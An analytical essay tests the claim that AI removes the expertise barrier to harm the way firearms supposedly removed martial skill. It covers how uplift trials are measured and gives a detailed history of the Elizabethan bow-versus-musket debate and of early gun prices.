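# Does AI erase the expertise barrier to harm the way gunpowder erased martial skill?

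## The comparison and the terms it needs

The gunpowder comparison is the argument that AI is replacing technical knowledge the way firearms replaced martial skill. People who make it usually start with the archer or the knight, who needed years of practice to become dangerous, and contrast him with the man with a gun, who needed weeks. On this account, firearms gave anyone who could hold one the kind of force that had once required training. In the same way, the argument goes, someone who wants to cause serious harm but never studied microbiology or computer security can now ask a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for help instead of spending years learning. AI companies reason partly in this way when they decide how much protection a new model needs.

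Adam Smith's classic account of firearms in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) is more careful than the versions now in circulation. He wrote that the gun "by no means puts the awkward upon a level with the skilful", though it brings the two closer than before. Earlier soldiers had to learn their weapons singly or under a master, as people learn fencing, while a man with a firearm could learn enough by practising in a large body of troops. Smith thought firearms reduced the need for individual skill but increased the need for discipline, because battles now depended mostly on order and prompt obedience. This was his opinion, with no measurements behind it, and historians still dispute how much training firearms saved.

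Few people who write about AI and violence mention gunpowder. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, compares AI with the fate of archers and swordsmen, but it is about jobs. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, an article for the security magazine War on the Rocks, Fishman (2026) uses a later gun, the AK-47, as his comparison. He argues that AI turns mediocre programmers into good ones and lets people who are not engineers build things, and he expects it to have a similar effect on violence. "Raising the capability floor is as revolutionary as blowing away the ceiling," he writes. He worries about small groups making fairly simple attacks, often with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

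Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, that extremists have historically lacked capability more than motive. A model may be able to help a user work out what went wrong, which a manual cannot do, and Klempner thinks this compresses years of study and practice into hours. Klempner also says that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort of a plot doubles. If that rule held, a tool that halved the effort would double the number who carry on, even if it taught them nothing they could not have found elsewhere.

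The version that is hardest to answer is in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Following the computer scientist Bill Joy, he argues that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, so attacks are rare as long as only a few highly trained people have the ability. Ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, since a person able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a career and a great deal to lose. An AI that could guide an average person through the work would break that correlation, and among millions of users, one with the motive would sooner or later turn up. Amodei thinks the best objection is that disturbed people may not want this kind of attack or may lack the patience for months of work, but he considers it reckless to rely on that.

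All three authors have a commercial stake in the argument. Fishman's company and Klempner's employer sell safety services to AI developers (Fishman declares the interest in his article), and Anthropic sells AI. But others make parts of the argument too. Brookings' *Democratizing harm* makes the point about barriers to entry for armed groups, hackers and drug traffickers, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the point that the same person rarely has both motive and expertise.

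### Four claims in one argument

The comparison runs together four claims, and evidence can go against any one of them while leaving the others alone.

1. The floor rises: a person without training can do more with the tool than without it.
2. The expertise gap narrows: untrained users catch up with trained ones, so that the two groups do not simply move up together.
3. Expertise was what held harm back, and not money, materials, organisation, fear of arrest or plain lack of interest.
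4. The change is fast, so that whoever has to defend against it has little time to adjust.

Adam Smith accepted that firearms narrowed the gap between clumsy and skilful soldiers, but he still held that a part-time militia would always be much inferior to a well-drilled standing army. Someone could likewise accept that AI makes novices far better at laboratory work but expect no more attacks, because they think the obstacle was always getting access to a laboratory.

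The modern authors also rely on different claims. Fishman's argument requires the floor to rise but hardly requires the gap to narrow, because a novice's victim is no safer if experts have improved even more. Amodei's argument requires the floor to rise a long way, and it requires the need for expertise to have been the real restraint on harm. The urgency of his essay also depends on the change coming soon. He thinks AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields could be one or two years away, though he allows that it could take considerably longer.

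### What the words mean

The labour economist David Autor (2024) defines expertise as the knowledge or competency that a particular task requires. By this definition, a virologist is a novice at breaking into computer networks. A novice here is a person without training in the field under test, and a trained person has professional or graduate training in it. Studies draw the line in different places. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For every field except the nuclear one, they required their "non-experts" to have taken at least one relevant college-level course, and they excluded anyone with a completed degree in the subject.

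Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than a comparable group does without it, usually with only the internet. A chatbot's correct answer provides no uplift if the same person would have found it just as quickly with a search engine. Organizations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, the British government's AI institute limits it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for a model's improvement over its predecessor. That last measure involves no people and can't be converted into the others.

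The floor is the least that an untrained user can achieve, and the ceiling is the most that the best user can. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) applies this distinction to language models and to specialised design tools that learn from biological data. Sandbrink expected language models to make existing capabilities available to more people, and the design tools to raise the limit of what experts could do. Together they might give many people access to a higher ceiling. The gunpowder comparison is about the floor. A weapon that only specialists can operate raises the ceiling but doesn't increase what anyone else can do.

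A bottleneck is something other than the tool that the task still needs and that remains scarce, such as materials, money, organisation or practice.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people normally learn by doing or from a teacher. Sandbrink distinguishes three types. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as handling a pipette well. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be put into words, but nobody has recorded it. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in several fields, none of whom has all of it. He thought AI assistants would leave somatic knowledge largely untouched and might reduce the other two. How much tacit knowledge ever mattered is disputed, and Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely on it too much.

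### Two measures of the same gap

The expertise gap is the difference in results between novices and trained people. Researchers can state it as a ratio or in percentage points, and one measure can grow while the other shrinks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who succeed | 5% | 20% |
| Trained people who succeed | 40% | 70% |
| Ratio of trained to novice | 8 | 3.5 |
| Gap in percentage points | 35 | 50 |

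The novices' success rate quadrupled while the trained people's less than doubled, so the ratio of trained to novice success rates fell by more than half. But trained people gained 30 percentage points and novices only 15, so the difference between the two rates grew. It is therefore accurate to say that AI narrows the expertise gap in this table if the gap is measured as a ratio, and that AI widens it if the gap is measured as a difference.

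The fall in the ratio is less impressive than it looks. Once novices succeed 20% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 5, because trained people cannot succeed more than 100% of the time, so it had to fall from 8 however much AI helped trained people. The ratio of failure rates rises instead, with novices going from about 1.6 times as likely to fail as trained people (95% against 60%) to about 2.7 times as likely (80% against 30%).

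Health researchers face the same problem when they compare rich and poor, and they have argued about it for years. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* notes that ratios are almost bound to be small when the overall level is high, while differences in percentage points are small when the level is very high or very low. The two measures disagree most often when the groups start far apart. In calculations from *Measuring health disparities* that raised disease rates at random, the measures agreed on whether the gap had grown or shrunk 97% of the time if the groups began at 20% and 19%, but only half the time if they began at 20% and 0.1%. The success rates of novices and experts at a hard technical task look much more like the second pair.

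The better measure depends on the question. An employer deciding whether training is still worth the cost should look at the gap in points, which widens in the table, so training has become worth more. For the question of harm, neither measure is quite enough, because the size of each group also matters. Suppose 1,000 novices and 50 trained people attempt the task. Without AI, 50 novices and 20 trained people succeed. With AI, 200 novices and 35 trained people do. Novices account for 150 of the 165 additional successes, even though the gap in points has widened. Amodei's argument can therefore hold even if the evidence shows that AI helps experts more.

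### Stages that multiply, and a weakest stage that sets the limit

Most serious technical projects have several stages, and AI may help with some and not with others. Take four unnamed stages, again invented, at which a novice has chances of success of 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. If passing one stage has no bearing on passing the next, the chance of finishing is the product:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200.

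Now let AI raise the first stage from 0.1 to 0.8. The product becomes 0.04, or one in 25, which is an eightfold rise.

The other way to calculate the total is to set it equal to the value of the weakest stage. The novice then starts at 0.1, the value of the first stage. After AI raises that stage to 0.8, the third stage is the weakest, so the total is 0.2. Under this rule the same help only doubles the result, and further help with the first stage would add nothing.

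Multiplication suits projects whose stages test unrelated things, so that passing the first stage doesn't make someone more likely to pass the third. The weakest-stage rule suits projects in which one underlying ability decides everything. Anyone who can pass the hardest stage can also pass the easier ones, so the share who finish equals the share who pass the hardest. This rule also suits production, where the slowest step limits output. Real projects probably fall between the two rules.

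Suppose a trial tests only the first stage and finds that success rises from 10% to 80%. A reader who multiplies the stages will conclude that the danger has grown eightfold. A reader who looks for the weakest stage will accept the same trial numbers but conclude that the danger has doubled and that the third stage is now the bottleneck. If AI instead raises the second stage from 0.5 to 1, the two readers will disagree about whether the danger has grown at all, because the product doubles from 0.005 to 0.01 while the weakest stage stays at 0.1.

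Gupta and colleagues avoid having to choose a rule by asking expert graders to score each stage of a written plan and also estimate the chance that the whole plan would work. But the overall estimate is a judgement about a document, and nobody can check it by carrying out the plan.

### How an uplift trial works

A controlled uplift trial uses a design from medicine. Researchers recruit participants, often novices, and randomly assign each one to work with or without AI. Random assignment balances talent, patience and prior knowledge between the groups on average, so a difference too large to put down to chance is evidence that the AI caused it. The group without AI usually keeps basic internet access, as described in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests. Ideally, scorers do not know which group produced the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large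 trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and blocked language models on the control group's computers and network. They also gave everyone the same training in using AI before assigning the groups. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* applied a randomised design to computer security, with 157 participants.

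The main result is often a risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the event is often illness or death. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For the invented novices above, whose success rate was 5% without AI and 20% with it, the ratio is 4.

A ratio of 4 is more trustworthy when it comes from a larger trial. With 20 people in each group, it means four successes against one, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to about 33. With 200 in each group, it means 40 successes against 10, and the interval shrinks to roughly 2.1 to 7.8. If researchers repeated a trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. In practice, readers treat the interval as the range of effects that the data do not rule out. The small trial is compatible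 with AI halving success or multiplying it thirtyfold. When an interval includes 1, the trial has shown neither an effect nor the absence of one, and if the interval is wide, there could be a large effect that the trial was too small to detect. Some researchers instead report a credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value if their stated assumptions hold.

A single yes-or-no outcome leaves out much of what a trial could show, especially when few people finish. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points along the way, and Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone for each task as well as a final one. Finding the weakest stage also requires measurements like these.

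Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials about the problems they faced. Members of the control group can use a chatbot at home, which shrinks the measured difference. Participants know whether they have AI, and their expectations may change how they work. The developer can change the model halfway through the trial. Students have to stand in for attackers, who have different motives and resources. A trial also has to pick one route to a goal, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

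Even a flawless trial provides evidence mainly about the first two claims, on the floor and the gap. Hong and colleagues gave both groups a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. This is the right way to isolate the effect of AI on skill, but it means the trial cannot show how far a novice would get if they had to find a laboratory first.

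## Did firearms need less training than bows?

The claim that firearms required less training than bows took its modern form in a 1955 lecture by the historian Michael Roberts on what he called the military revolution. Roberts thought the bow was a better weapon than sixteenth-century firearms, but that armies still gained from switching because training became simpler and cheaper. Thomas Esper made a similar argument about the English army in a 1965 article. He also rated the longbow above the guns that replaced it, and he attributed its disappearance largely to the decline of archery among the English.

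In *Gunpowder and Galleys* (1974), a history of Mediterranean galley warfare, John Guilmartin wrote that a good sergeant could produce a passable gunner in a few days, while a competent archer took many years and "a whole way of life". He had in mind the Ottoman Empire, which quickly built a new fleet after its defeat at Lepanto in 1571 but, he thought, could not replace the archers who had died there.

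England is the other standard example. DeVries (1997) points out in *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* that historians since at least the sixteenth century have credited the longbow with changing how the English fought, and have regarded England as the only power with the skill to use it. The law helped maintain that skill. A statute of 1511–12 required men under sixty, except the lame, the clergy and judges, to practise with the longbow, and required parents to provide every boy from seven to seventeen with a bow and two arrows.

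The physical argument for the training theory is that an archer's muscles supply all the energy in an arrow, while a gunner's energy comes from the powder, so a weak man's bullet flies as hard as a strong man's. For the same length of pull, an arrow's energy rises roughly in line with the bow's draw weight, which is the force needed to pull it back fully. A 130-pound bow therefore gives an arrow about twice as much energy as a 65-pound one. *Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers* firmly opposes the training theory but accepts most of this argument. It comes from the blog Bow vs. Musket, whose writer shoots both weapons and has collected what sixteenth-century soldiers wrote about them. It grants that some historical bows may have had draw weights above 200 pounds, and that a weak man could not have drawn them.

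Aiming is easier with a gun too. An arrow shot at long range comes down steeply, so an archer who has the direction right can still misjudge the distance. Barnabe Rich, in *A right exelent and pleasaunt dialogue* (1574), wrote that an archer could shoot wide, short or too far, but a gunner could only shoot wide, because the bullet stayed within the height of a man throughout its flight. Rich exaggerated, but the blog's author finds that a musket ball flies fairly level for the first 50 to 80 yards. Most muskets also had a front sight. Medieval bows had none, and an archer had to hold his body exactly the same way for every shot. The author has shot many thousands of arrows and is still more accurate with a musket.

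### The case against

Modern scholars who favour the training explanation reach it partly by elimination. If the longbow had better range, accuracy and rate of shooting, armies must have dropped it for some other reason, and ease of training is an obvious candidate. Anyone who thinks the gun was simply the better weapon doesn't need training to explain the switch, though firearms may still have needed less of it.

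Lindsay Boynton, in *The Elizabethan Militia* (1967), called the argument "specious" and thought it looked like a propagandist's sophistry. He pointed out that military training was becoming more thorough just when guns were supposed to be making it unnecessary. Commanders had once given levies a little instruction on the way to battle. The Elizabethan trained bands, the part of the militia that received regular instruction, were based on the assumption that every soldier needed a minimum of discipline and teaching. But Boynton compared only the training that the state provided, which leaves out the training the old levies did at home from the age of seven, and that was most of their training.

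David Eltis answered Roberts directly in *The Military Revolution in Sixteenth Century Europe* (1995). He argued that arquebusiers, musketeers, pikemen and cavalry with pistols all needed considerable training to be effective. He also said that no writer of the time, even among those who doubted that guns were better than bows, claimed that the new weapons needed less training. Gervase Phillips (1999), writing on the longbow and the "hackbutt", an old name for the arquebus, also explained the move from bows to guns by how the weapons performed in the fighting of the day rather than by how quickly men could learn them.

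So a good deal depends on what soldiers wrote at the time, which was mainly about two kinds of long gun. The lighter was the arquebus, and the English often called a version of it a caliver. The heavier was the musket, which a soldier fired from a forked rest. Most of these guns were matchlocks, which used a smouldering cord called the match to set off the powder. Men who carried either gun were called "shot".

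### What Elizabethan soldiers argued about

Sir John Smythe, the bow's great defender, wrote in *Certain Discourses* (1590) that he would risk his life among 8,000 well-chosen archers against 20,000 of the best gunmen in Christendom. Sir Roger Williams, in his *Briefe Discourse of VVarre* (1590), preferred 500 musketeers to 1,500 bowmen. Robert Barret, in *The Theorike and Practike of Moderne VVarres* (1598), thought 600 good musketeers or 800 good arquebusiers would drive a thousand bowmen from their ground. Writers also disagreed about how fast the weapons shot. Smythe estimated that an archer shot four or five arrows for every bullet, Rich estimated eight arrows for every five bullets, and Barret thought the archer would hardly manage one extra shot in five.

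According to Bow vs. Musket, which tries to list every English comment on bows and muskets published in the century, nobody on either side recommended guns because men could learn them quickly or cheaply. Smythe's book is a good check on this because he takes up his opponents' arguments one at a time to refute them, and none of the objections he answers is that gunners take less time to train. His opponents had told him that bows weaken in summer heat, that an army abroad cannot find arrows, that archers lose their strength in camp, that Englishmen are weaker than their forefathers, that a few horsemen can ride down many archers, and that arrows will not go through a leather jerkin.

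Smythe cites training as a reason to keep the bow. He wrote that the English had become excellent archers through natural inclination and good laws, "without any public cost & charges either to King or Realm". Soldiers on the continent, he argued, lived with garrisons and continual war and practised constantly with firearms. If England gave up the bow, it would have to hurriedly train men who had never handled a gun and send them against veterans. The blog quotes Smythe accurately here and also accurately describes his complaints about badly trained gunners.

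Writers who favoured guns also insisted on practice. In Rich's dialogue, the god Mercury persuades an English soldier that the caliver is the stronger weapon, then warns him that it takes time to learn. An unpractised user, he says, is more likely to endanger himself and the friends beside him than the enemy. Barret agreed that unskilled gunners "may do vnto themselues more hurt then good". Thomas Kellie, whom the blog also quotes, counted this in favour of the bow, which could not blow up in a beginner's hands.

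Barret thought the old weapons could go to untrained men. Bow vs. Musket quotes a passage from page 25 of his book in which a gentleman asks whether people should throw away the bows and bills (hooked blades on poles) they have already paid for. The captain who speaks for Barret says no. He would give pikes, calivers and muskets to the trained men, and bows and bills to the rest, since most men can handle them. A Captain Yorke, writing from the siege of Rouen in the 1590s, wanted to give pikes and bows to the labourers who dug the trenches, on the grounds that these were "natural weapons and therefore need not teaching". William Neade, who promoted a weapon that combined the bow and the pike, called the bow "the easiest both to be had, and to be practised".

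In these passages, the bow is the weapon for untrained men and the gun is for trained ones, the reverse of the familiar story. But "untrained" here means without military instruction. Barret and Yorke could treat the bow as needing no teaching because English labourers had practised at their parish butts on Sundays since boyhood. Their advice makes sense only in a country full of archers, and we cannot infer from it how long a Frenchman who had never held a longbow would have needed to learn.

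The government's orders are ambiguous in a similar way. In May 1584 the Privy Council, the queen's chief advisers, told muster officials in the coastal counties to train fewer soldiers but to give first importance to "the training of the shot", meaning the gunners. In August 1586 it told the Earl of Huntingdon that the queen was chiefly anxious for the shot to be well trained, and in April 1588 it wanted the men of Hertfordshire completely trained, "especially the shot". The council may have put gunners first because they had the most to learn, because it thought they would decide the battle, or because archers already practised at their own expense. The orders do rule out the cruder version of the story, in which a government gives peasants guns and no training.

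### Strength, and a near miss for the familiar view

Smythe's opponents did not argue from training time, but they came close when they argued from strength. Rich asked his readers to imagine a thousand archers, levied in the ordinary way from two counties and kept in the field for a week in whatever weather came. He wrote that if a hundred of them could still shoot more than 200 yards, two hundred would fall short of 180, while every caliver would shoot 360 to 400 yards. Smythe thought such ranges meaningless, since the best Spanish officers would not let even their musketeers fire at moving troops beyond about 200 yards. His objection does not answer Rich's second point, that the archers varied much more than the guns did.

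Williams also estimated that fewer than 1,000 of every 5,000 bowmen could shoot strongly, and scarcely 500 after three or four months in the field. At those rates, the 1,500 bowmen he ranked below 500 musketeers would have included no more than 300 strong archers, and about 150 by the end of a campaign. Williams had a low opinion of archery in general, but a good part of his preference for the musket could have come from how few bowmen could shoot strongly.

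Smythe also reports the most general form of the argument, that a musketeer weakened by sickness or a long time in camp still hits as hard as a healthy one. This is about as close as the Elizabethan debate comes to the modern claim that a tool makes its least capable users more capable. Any man who can work a gun gets its full force, while a bow's full force requires the strength to draw it. William Garrard, in *The Arte of VVarre* (1591), took this difference for granted when he told each archer to choose a bow that suited his strength. Hugh Latimer, the Tudor bishop, remembered being given bigger bows as he grew, and said men would never shoot well "unless they be brought up to it". A reader who quotes Latimer on Bow vs. Musket adds that he has never seen anyone write this about muskets.

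Smythe replied that he saw no sign that sons were smaller than their fathers, and he blamed the shortage of good archers on magistrates who had let the archery laws lapse for thirty or forty years. He also said that gunners needed sound bodies, because an arquebusier had to stoop, run forward and fall back, and a musketeer had to carry a gun so heavy that using it without a support would lame him. He thought an archer with bad legs could still shoot if he was healthy from the waist up. Some of this is special pleading, but the point about weight is fair. A musketeer in 1590 still had to be strong to carry his gun, even though his strength, unlike an archer's, did not affect how hard his shot hit.

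Humfrey Barwick is the witness who could do the most to settle the matter. He grew up shooting the longbow, fought in France and the Low Countries, and in 1592 published a book against the longbow, *A breefe discourse, concerning the force and effect of all manuall weapons*. Bow vs. Musket's blog post *A Brief Discourse by Humfrey Barwick* (2015) accuses Esper of misreporting him, above all by claiming he conceded that the arquebus was accurate only to eight or ten yards. If the charge is right, it weakens Esper's case that the bow was the better weapon, but it has no bearing on how long either weapon took to learn.

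The blog's author writes in a comment that Barwick thought pikemen would be better trained in six days than a musketeer in sixty. Muskets were evidently harder to learn than pikes, but this remark, which people sometimes cite as proof that muskets were hard to learn, includes no figure for archers. A reader adds in another comment that Barwick claimed that, after a few months' practice with the arquebus, he could shoot as well as or better than the best archers in England, who had practised all their lives. Neither comment gives a page number. The two claims are compatible if both are accurate, since a musketeer could need ten times as long to train as a pikeman and still need only a small fraction of the time an archer did. The reader's comment would also mean that Barwick mentioned quick learning when nobody else in the debate did, though he seems to have meant it as praise of the gun's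 accuracy.

### Aiming, loading and keeping formation

Much of the disagreement goes away once "training" is divided into the things a soldier had to learn. Firearms made aiming easier, along with everything that depended on back and arm strength. The blog's author says this, and the physics supports it. Smythe disagreed. He complained that a gunner whose aim was off by the length of a grain of wheat would miss altogether, and that bullets smaller than the barrel flew unpredictably. The loose bullets were a fault of the gun that practice could not fix. That inaccuracy tends to narrow the gap between a beginner and an expert, because practice can't make a soldier more accurate than his weapon.

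Guns were harder to load than bows, and archery was almost no preparation for loading them. Smythe describes an archer who takes an arrow from its case, fits it to the string, draws and shoots, "almost in an instant". The arquebusier had to measure in his powder, pack it and the bullet tightly, put finer powder in the pan beside the barrel, and fix the burning match in its holder at the right length. A mistake at any step could stop the gun from firing or let the bullet roll out on to the ground. Smythe particularly distrusted men who loaded fast. He thought them better suited to scaring crows in a cornfield, because they put in uneven charges, left out the packing and fired without taking aim.

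The soldier did all of this with a lit match in his hand and gunpowder on his belt. Bow vs. Musket reports that at the siege of Leith, a badly trained man reached down to scoop up fresh powder while still holding his match, and the explosion killed and injured more men than the fighting had. An untrained archer was merely useless, but an untrained man with a matchlock could harm his own side.

Armies dealt with this by dividing the work into fixed movements and repeating them until soldiers no longer had to think. Jacob de Gheyn's *The Exercise of Armes*, first published in 1607, shows these movements in 117 drawings. The drawings cover the caliver and the pike as well as the musket, so their number is a poor measure of how complicated the musket was, though it is often used as one. The book is more useful as evidence that the movements could be taught. If an artist can draw a procedure posture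 by posture, a sergeant can teach it to a group of strangers on a timetable. In the terms Sandbrink uses for laboratory skills, loading a matchlock was largely "weak" tacit knowledge, which people can put into words if they take the trouble. Drawing a heavy bow was "somatic", and pictures could not give a grown man the shoulder strength of someone who had done it since childhood.

The gun replaced a skill that took years to develop with one that took weeks or months to drill, and it made that drill compulsory. Among untrained men, the strong now had less of an advantage over the weak. But a new gap opened between drilled and undrilled men, which an army could close if it was willing to spend the time and money on training.

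The third skill, moving in formation, also became more demanding, and much of it was no longer up to the individual soldier. Smythe describes the traditional formation of archers as broad in front and only seven or eight ranks deep, because men further back lost range and could not see. He scorned officers at Tilbury camp in 1588 who had put archers behind the pikes. Once in place, though, archers stood and shot. Gunners had to fire, fall back to reload while others took their place, and then come forward again. Garrard wanted them well spaced out, with their match and powder dry. A spark could spread between men who stood too close together, but too much space made the ranks lose the shape that the pikemen beside them depended on for protection.

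Even men with long service could not always do this. Thomas Digges, another military writer of the time, complained of soldiers who had spent years in the army and still could not march properly. At Tilbury, gunners from the wars in the Low Countries staged a mock skirmish for the Lord Treasurer and fired their guns into one another's necks, backs and legs. Smythe tells the story with relish and had a low opinion of the men who had trained these gunners, so he may have exaggerated. He adds that these veterans were no better than Spanish recruits with two months' pay used to be, which suggests that he still considered a gunner a beginner after two months.

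With firearms, officers made some of the judgements that archers had made for themselves. An archer at long range had to estimate the distance and choose his angle. Smythe describes Spanish gunners holding their fire until the enemy was within ten to twenty paces, and sometimes firing a few early shots on an officer's command to trick inexperienced opponents into wasting their first volley. A gunner needed to know how to load and when to obey, while his officer had to understand the ground, the range and the enemy. Smythe also claimed that most arquebusiers fired without aiming, and that thousands of bullets exchanged at 100 yards or less often hit fewer than thirty men. He was hostile to firearms, but if he was even roughly right, the ease of aiming a musket mattered less in battle than it does on a modern range, and a company's effectiveness depended more on how many men fired together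 and how close they were to the enemy.

### The comparison nobody recorded

A reader of Bow vs. Musket asked its author whether someone with no experience of either weapon would take as long to become a useful musketeer as a useful archer, even if ease of training did not drive the adoption of guns in a country that already had archers. The author replied that he did not know. He had found no source that compared how long complete beginners took to learn each weapon, and one was unlikely to exist for England, where almost every man had some experience with a bow and nobody trained archers formally. He thought Chinese military writers of the Ming or Qing period might have recorded the answer, because their armies trained both kinds of soldier, but few of those texts are available in English.

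He later narrowed his claim. He agreed that accuracy comes more easily with a musket, and said his article should have argued that musketeers were not *cheaper* to train. That is a good claim about budgets, but it is very different from the one in his title. He also doubted that an archer needed years of training and a very heavy bow to be of some use in war, and pointed out that modern bowhunters practise for two or three months before the season, though their bows are far better than medieval ones. Even so, he has found a real weakness in the usual comparison, which sets the best archers, trained from childhood, against merely adequate gunners.

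The commonly cited training times refer to different levels of skill. Guilmartin's few days are for a passable gunner. Barwick's sixty days are for a trained musketeer, by the standards of a professional who thought training important. The ten years or more cited for archers are for someone like the men of Agincourt. Nobody set a single standard, such as hitting a man-sized target at a set distance while keeping one's place in the ranks, and measured how long novices with each weapon took to reach it.

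The reader who asked the question suggested that a beginner with a matchlock might need as long as a beginner with a bow, or longer, before he endangered the enemy more than the men beside him. After that, the gunner would soon be about as good as he would ever get, while the archer would keep improving for years. This is only a guess, but it fits the Elizabethan evidence better than either side of the modern dispute does. It is consistent both with what Rich and Barret wrote about the dangers of unpractised gunners and with Guilmartin's view that a state could replace its gunners but not its best archers.

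The guess also applies to a particular kind of gun. When Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that men could learn enough by practising in large groups, the ordinary infantry weapon was the flintlock. It strikes its own spark, so it doesn't need the burning cord that was one of the chief hazards of the matchlock. English commanders had turned away from the bow well over a century earlier. By the Napoleonic wars, Russian soldiers were firing six practice rounds a year, according to a figure the same reader takes from the historian Dominic Lieven.

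## How fast firearms spread and who gained force from them

English coroners' records give a rough measure of how quickly guns spread outside the army. *Firearms accidents in sixteenth-century England* (Gunn and Gromelski, 2023) uses about 9,000 inquest reports on accidental deaths from almost every county. Ninety-six of the deaths involved guns or gunpowder, the earliest in 1519. Gun deaths stayed well below 1% of the total until around 1580, then rose to about 2% in the 1580s and 1590s. Accidents are an indirect measure, since careless owners or a new fashion for shooting birds would raise the count even without more guns. But the timing fits the decline of archery. REF's *Everyday life and accidental death in sixteenth-century England*, a summary of the same project for the official assessment of British university research, reports that archery practice was widespread but declined from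 the 1540s as gun accidents increased.

The militia moved from bows to firearms in stages. In 1567 the government wanted to train 4,000 arquebusiers but dropped the plan for lack of money. In 1573, according to Bow vs. Musket, it separated the trained bands, who practised with firearms and pikes, from the other men, who mostly had bows and only turned out for an occasional inspection. The bow survived for decades in this lesser role. In 1623 the Privy Council told small groups of soldiers to practise on holidays and after evening prayer on Sundays, as people had once done with the bow.

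Charles I was fond of archery and tried to revive it. In 1627 he ordered that a quarter of the men for an expedition to the Île de Ré, off the west coast of France, should carry bows. No English army had included so many archers since the mid-1500s, and the order came so late that some of the men had already left their counties. Some archers reached the siege, though probably fewer than Charles had ordered. He gave up in 1631, when he seems to have withdrawn the commission that enforced archery practice. Bow vs. Musket says he repealed Henry VIII's archery statute, but the text it quotes refers to abuses "committed by colour of the said Commission".

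Italy started earlier. VoegelinView's *To Arms*, a review of a recent book on early guns by the historian Catherine Fletcher, says handguns with long wooden stocks had appeared there by 1431. Fletcher writes in *The long history of debates about gun control* that Cerignola, a Spanish victory in southern Italy in 1503, was probably the first battle in which handguns were key.

Japan adopted firearms much faster. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths soon learned to copy them. In 1575 the warlord Oda Nobunaga used massed gunners to defeat the Takeda clan at Nagashino, though historians dispute the traditional story of how they fired. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) credits the Japanese with discovering volley fire, in which ranks of gunners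 take turns to shoot and reload, about 20 years before western Europeans did.

Rebels in Japan used guns too. Skilled gunmen from Kii province fought for the Buddhist leagues that held a fortified temple at Osaka against Nobunaga for ten years. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had taken over Nobunaga's conquests, ordered farmers throughout the country to hand in their swords, bows, spears and guns. The disarmament was never complete, since many villages later kept guns under licence to protect their crops from deer and boar, but villagers had lost the right to arm themselves as they liked.

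Guns spread slowly in some places, including China, where gunpowder weapons were invented. China's main enemies were nomads from the north, and mounted archers and cavalry with swords were far more effective against them than guns. Hoffman takes this point from Kenneth Chase's *Firearms: A Global History to 1700* (2003). Guns also seem to have been expensive in China. Measured in food, a musket there in 1619 or 1630 cost three to nine times as much as in France or England, though Hoffman warns that he has too few Chinese prices for a firm conclusion.

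### What happened to the price of a gun

Hoffman, an economic historian, used prices to estimate how quickly European gunmakers improved. If many small workshops compete and anyone can open another, nobody can charge much more than a gun costs to make, so prices follow costs. Costs can fall because labour and materials become cheaper, or because makers get more out of the same labour and materials. Hoffman removes the first effect, and what remains is growth in total factor productivity, which means output per unit of all inputs combined. Leaving out random error, his equation is:

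ln(p/w) − [s₁ ln(w₁/w) + s₂ ln(w₂/w) + …] = a − bt

Here p is the price of the gun, w is the skilled wage, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the prices of the other inputs. Each s is an input's share of the total cost, a is a constant, t is the year and b is the yearly rate of productivity growth. For English handguns, Hoffman assumes that skilled labour made up half the cost and iron, wood and capital a sixth each.

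Suppose a pistol costs 20 days of a craftsman's wages at first and 10 days' wages a century later. If the other inputs still cost the same number of days' wages, makers are producing twice as much from the same inputs, so productivity has grown about 0.7% a year. If the price of iron had also halved, that alone would have made the pistol about 11% cheaper, because iron is a sixth of the cost. Productivity growth would then be a little under 0.6% a year.

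As a second method, Hoffman compared weapons with civilian goods that smiths made in a similar way, spades in England and lathing nails in France. If pistols become cheaper compared with spades, gunmakers are probably improving faster than spade makers. These are his estimates of productivity growth, in per cent a year:

| Weapon | Period | From the cost of inputs | From spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
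| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

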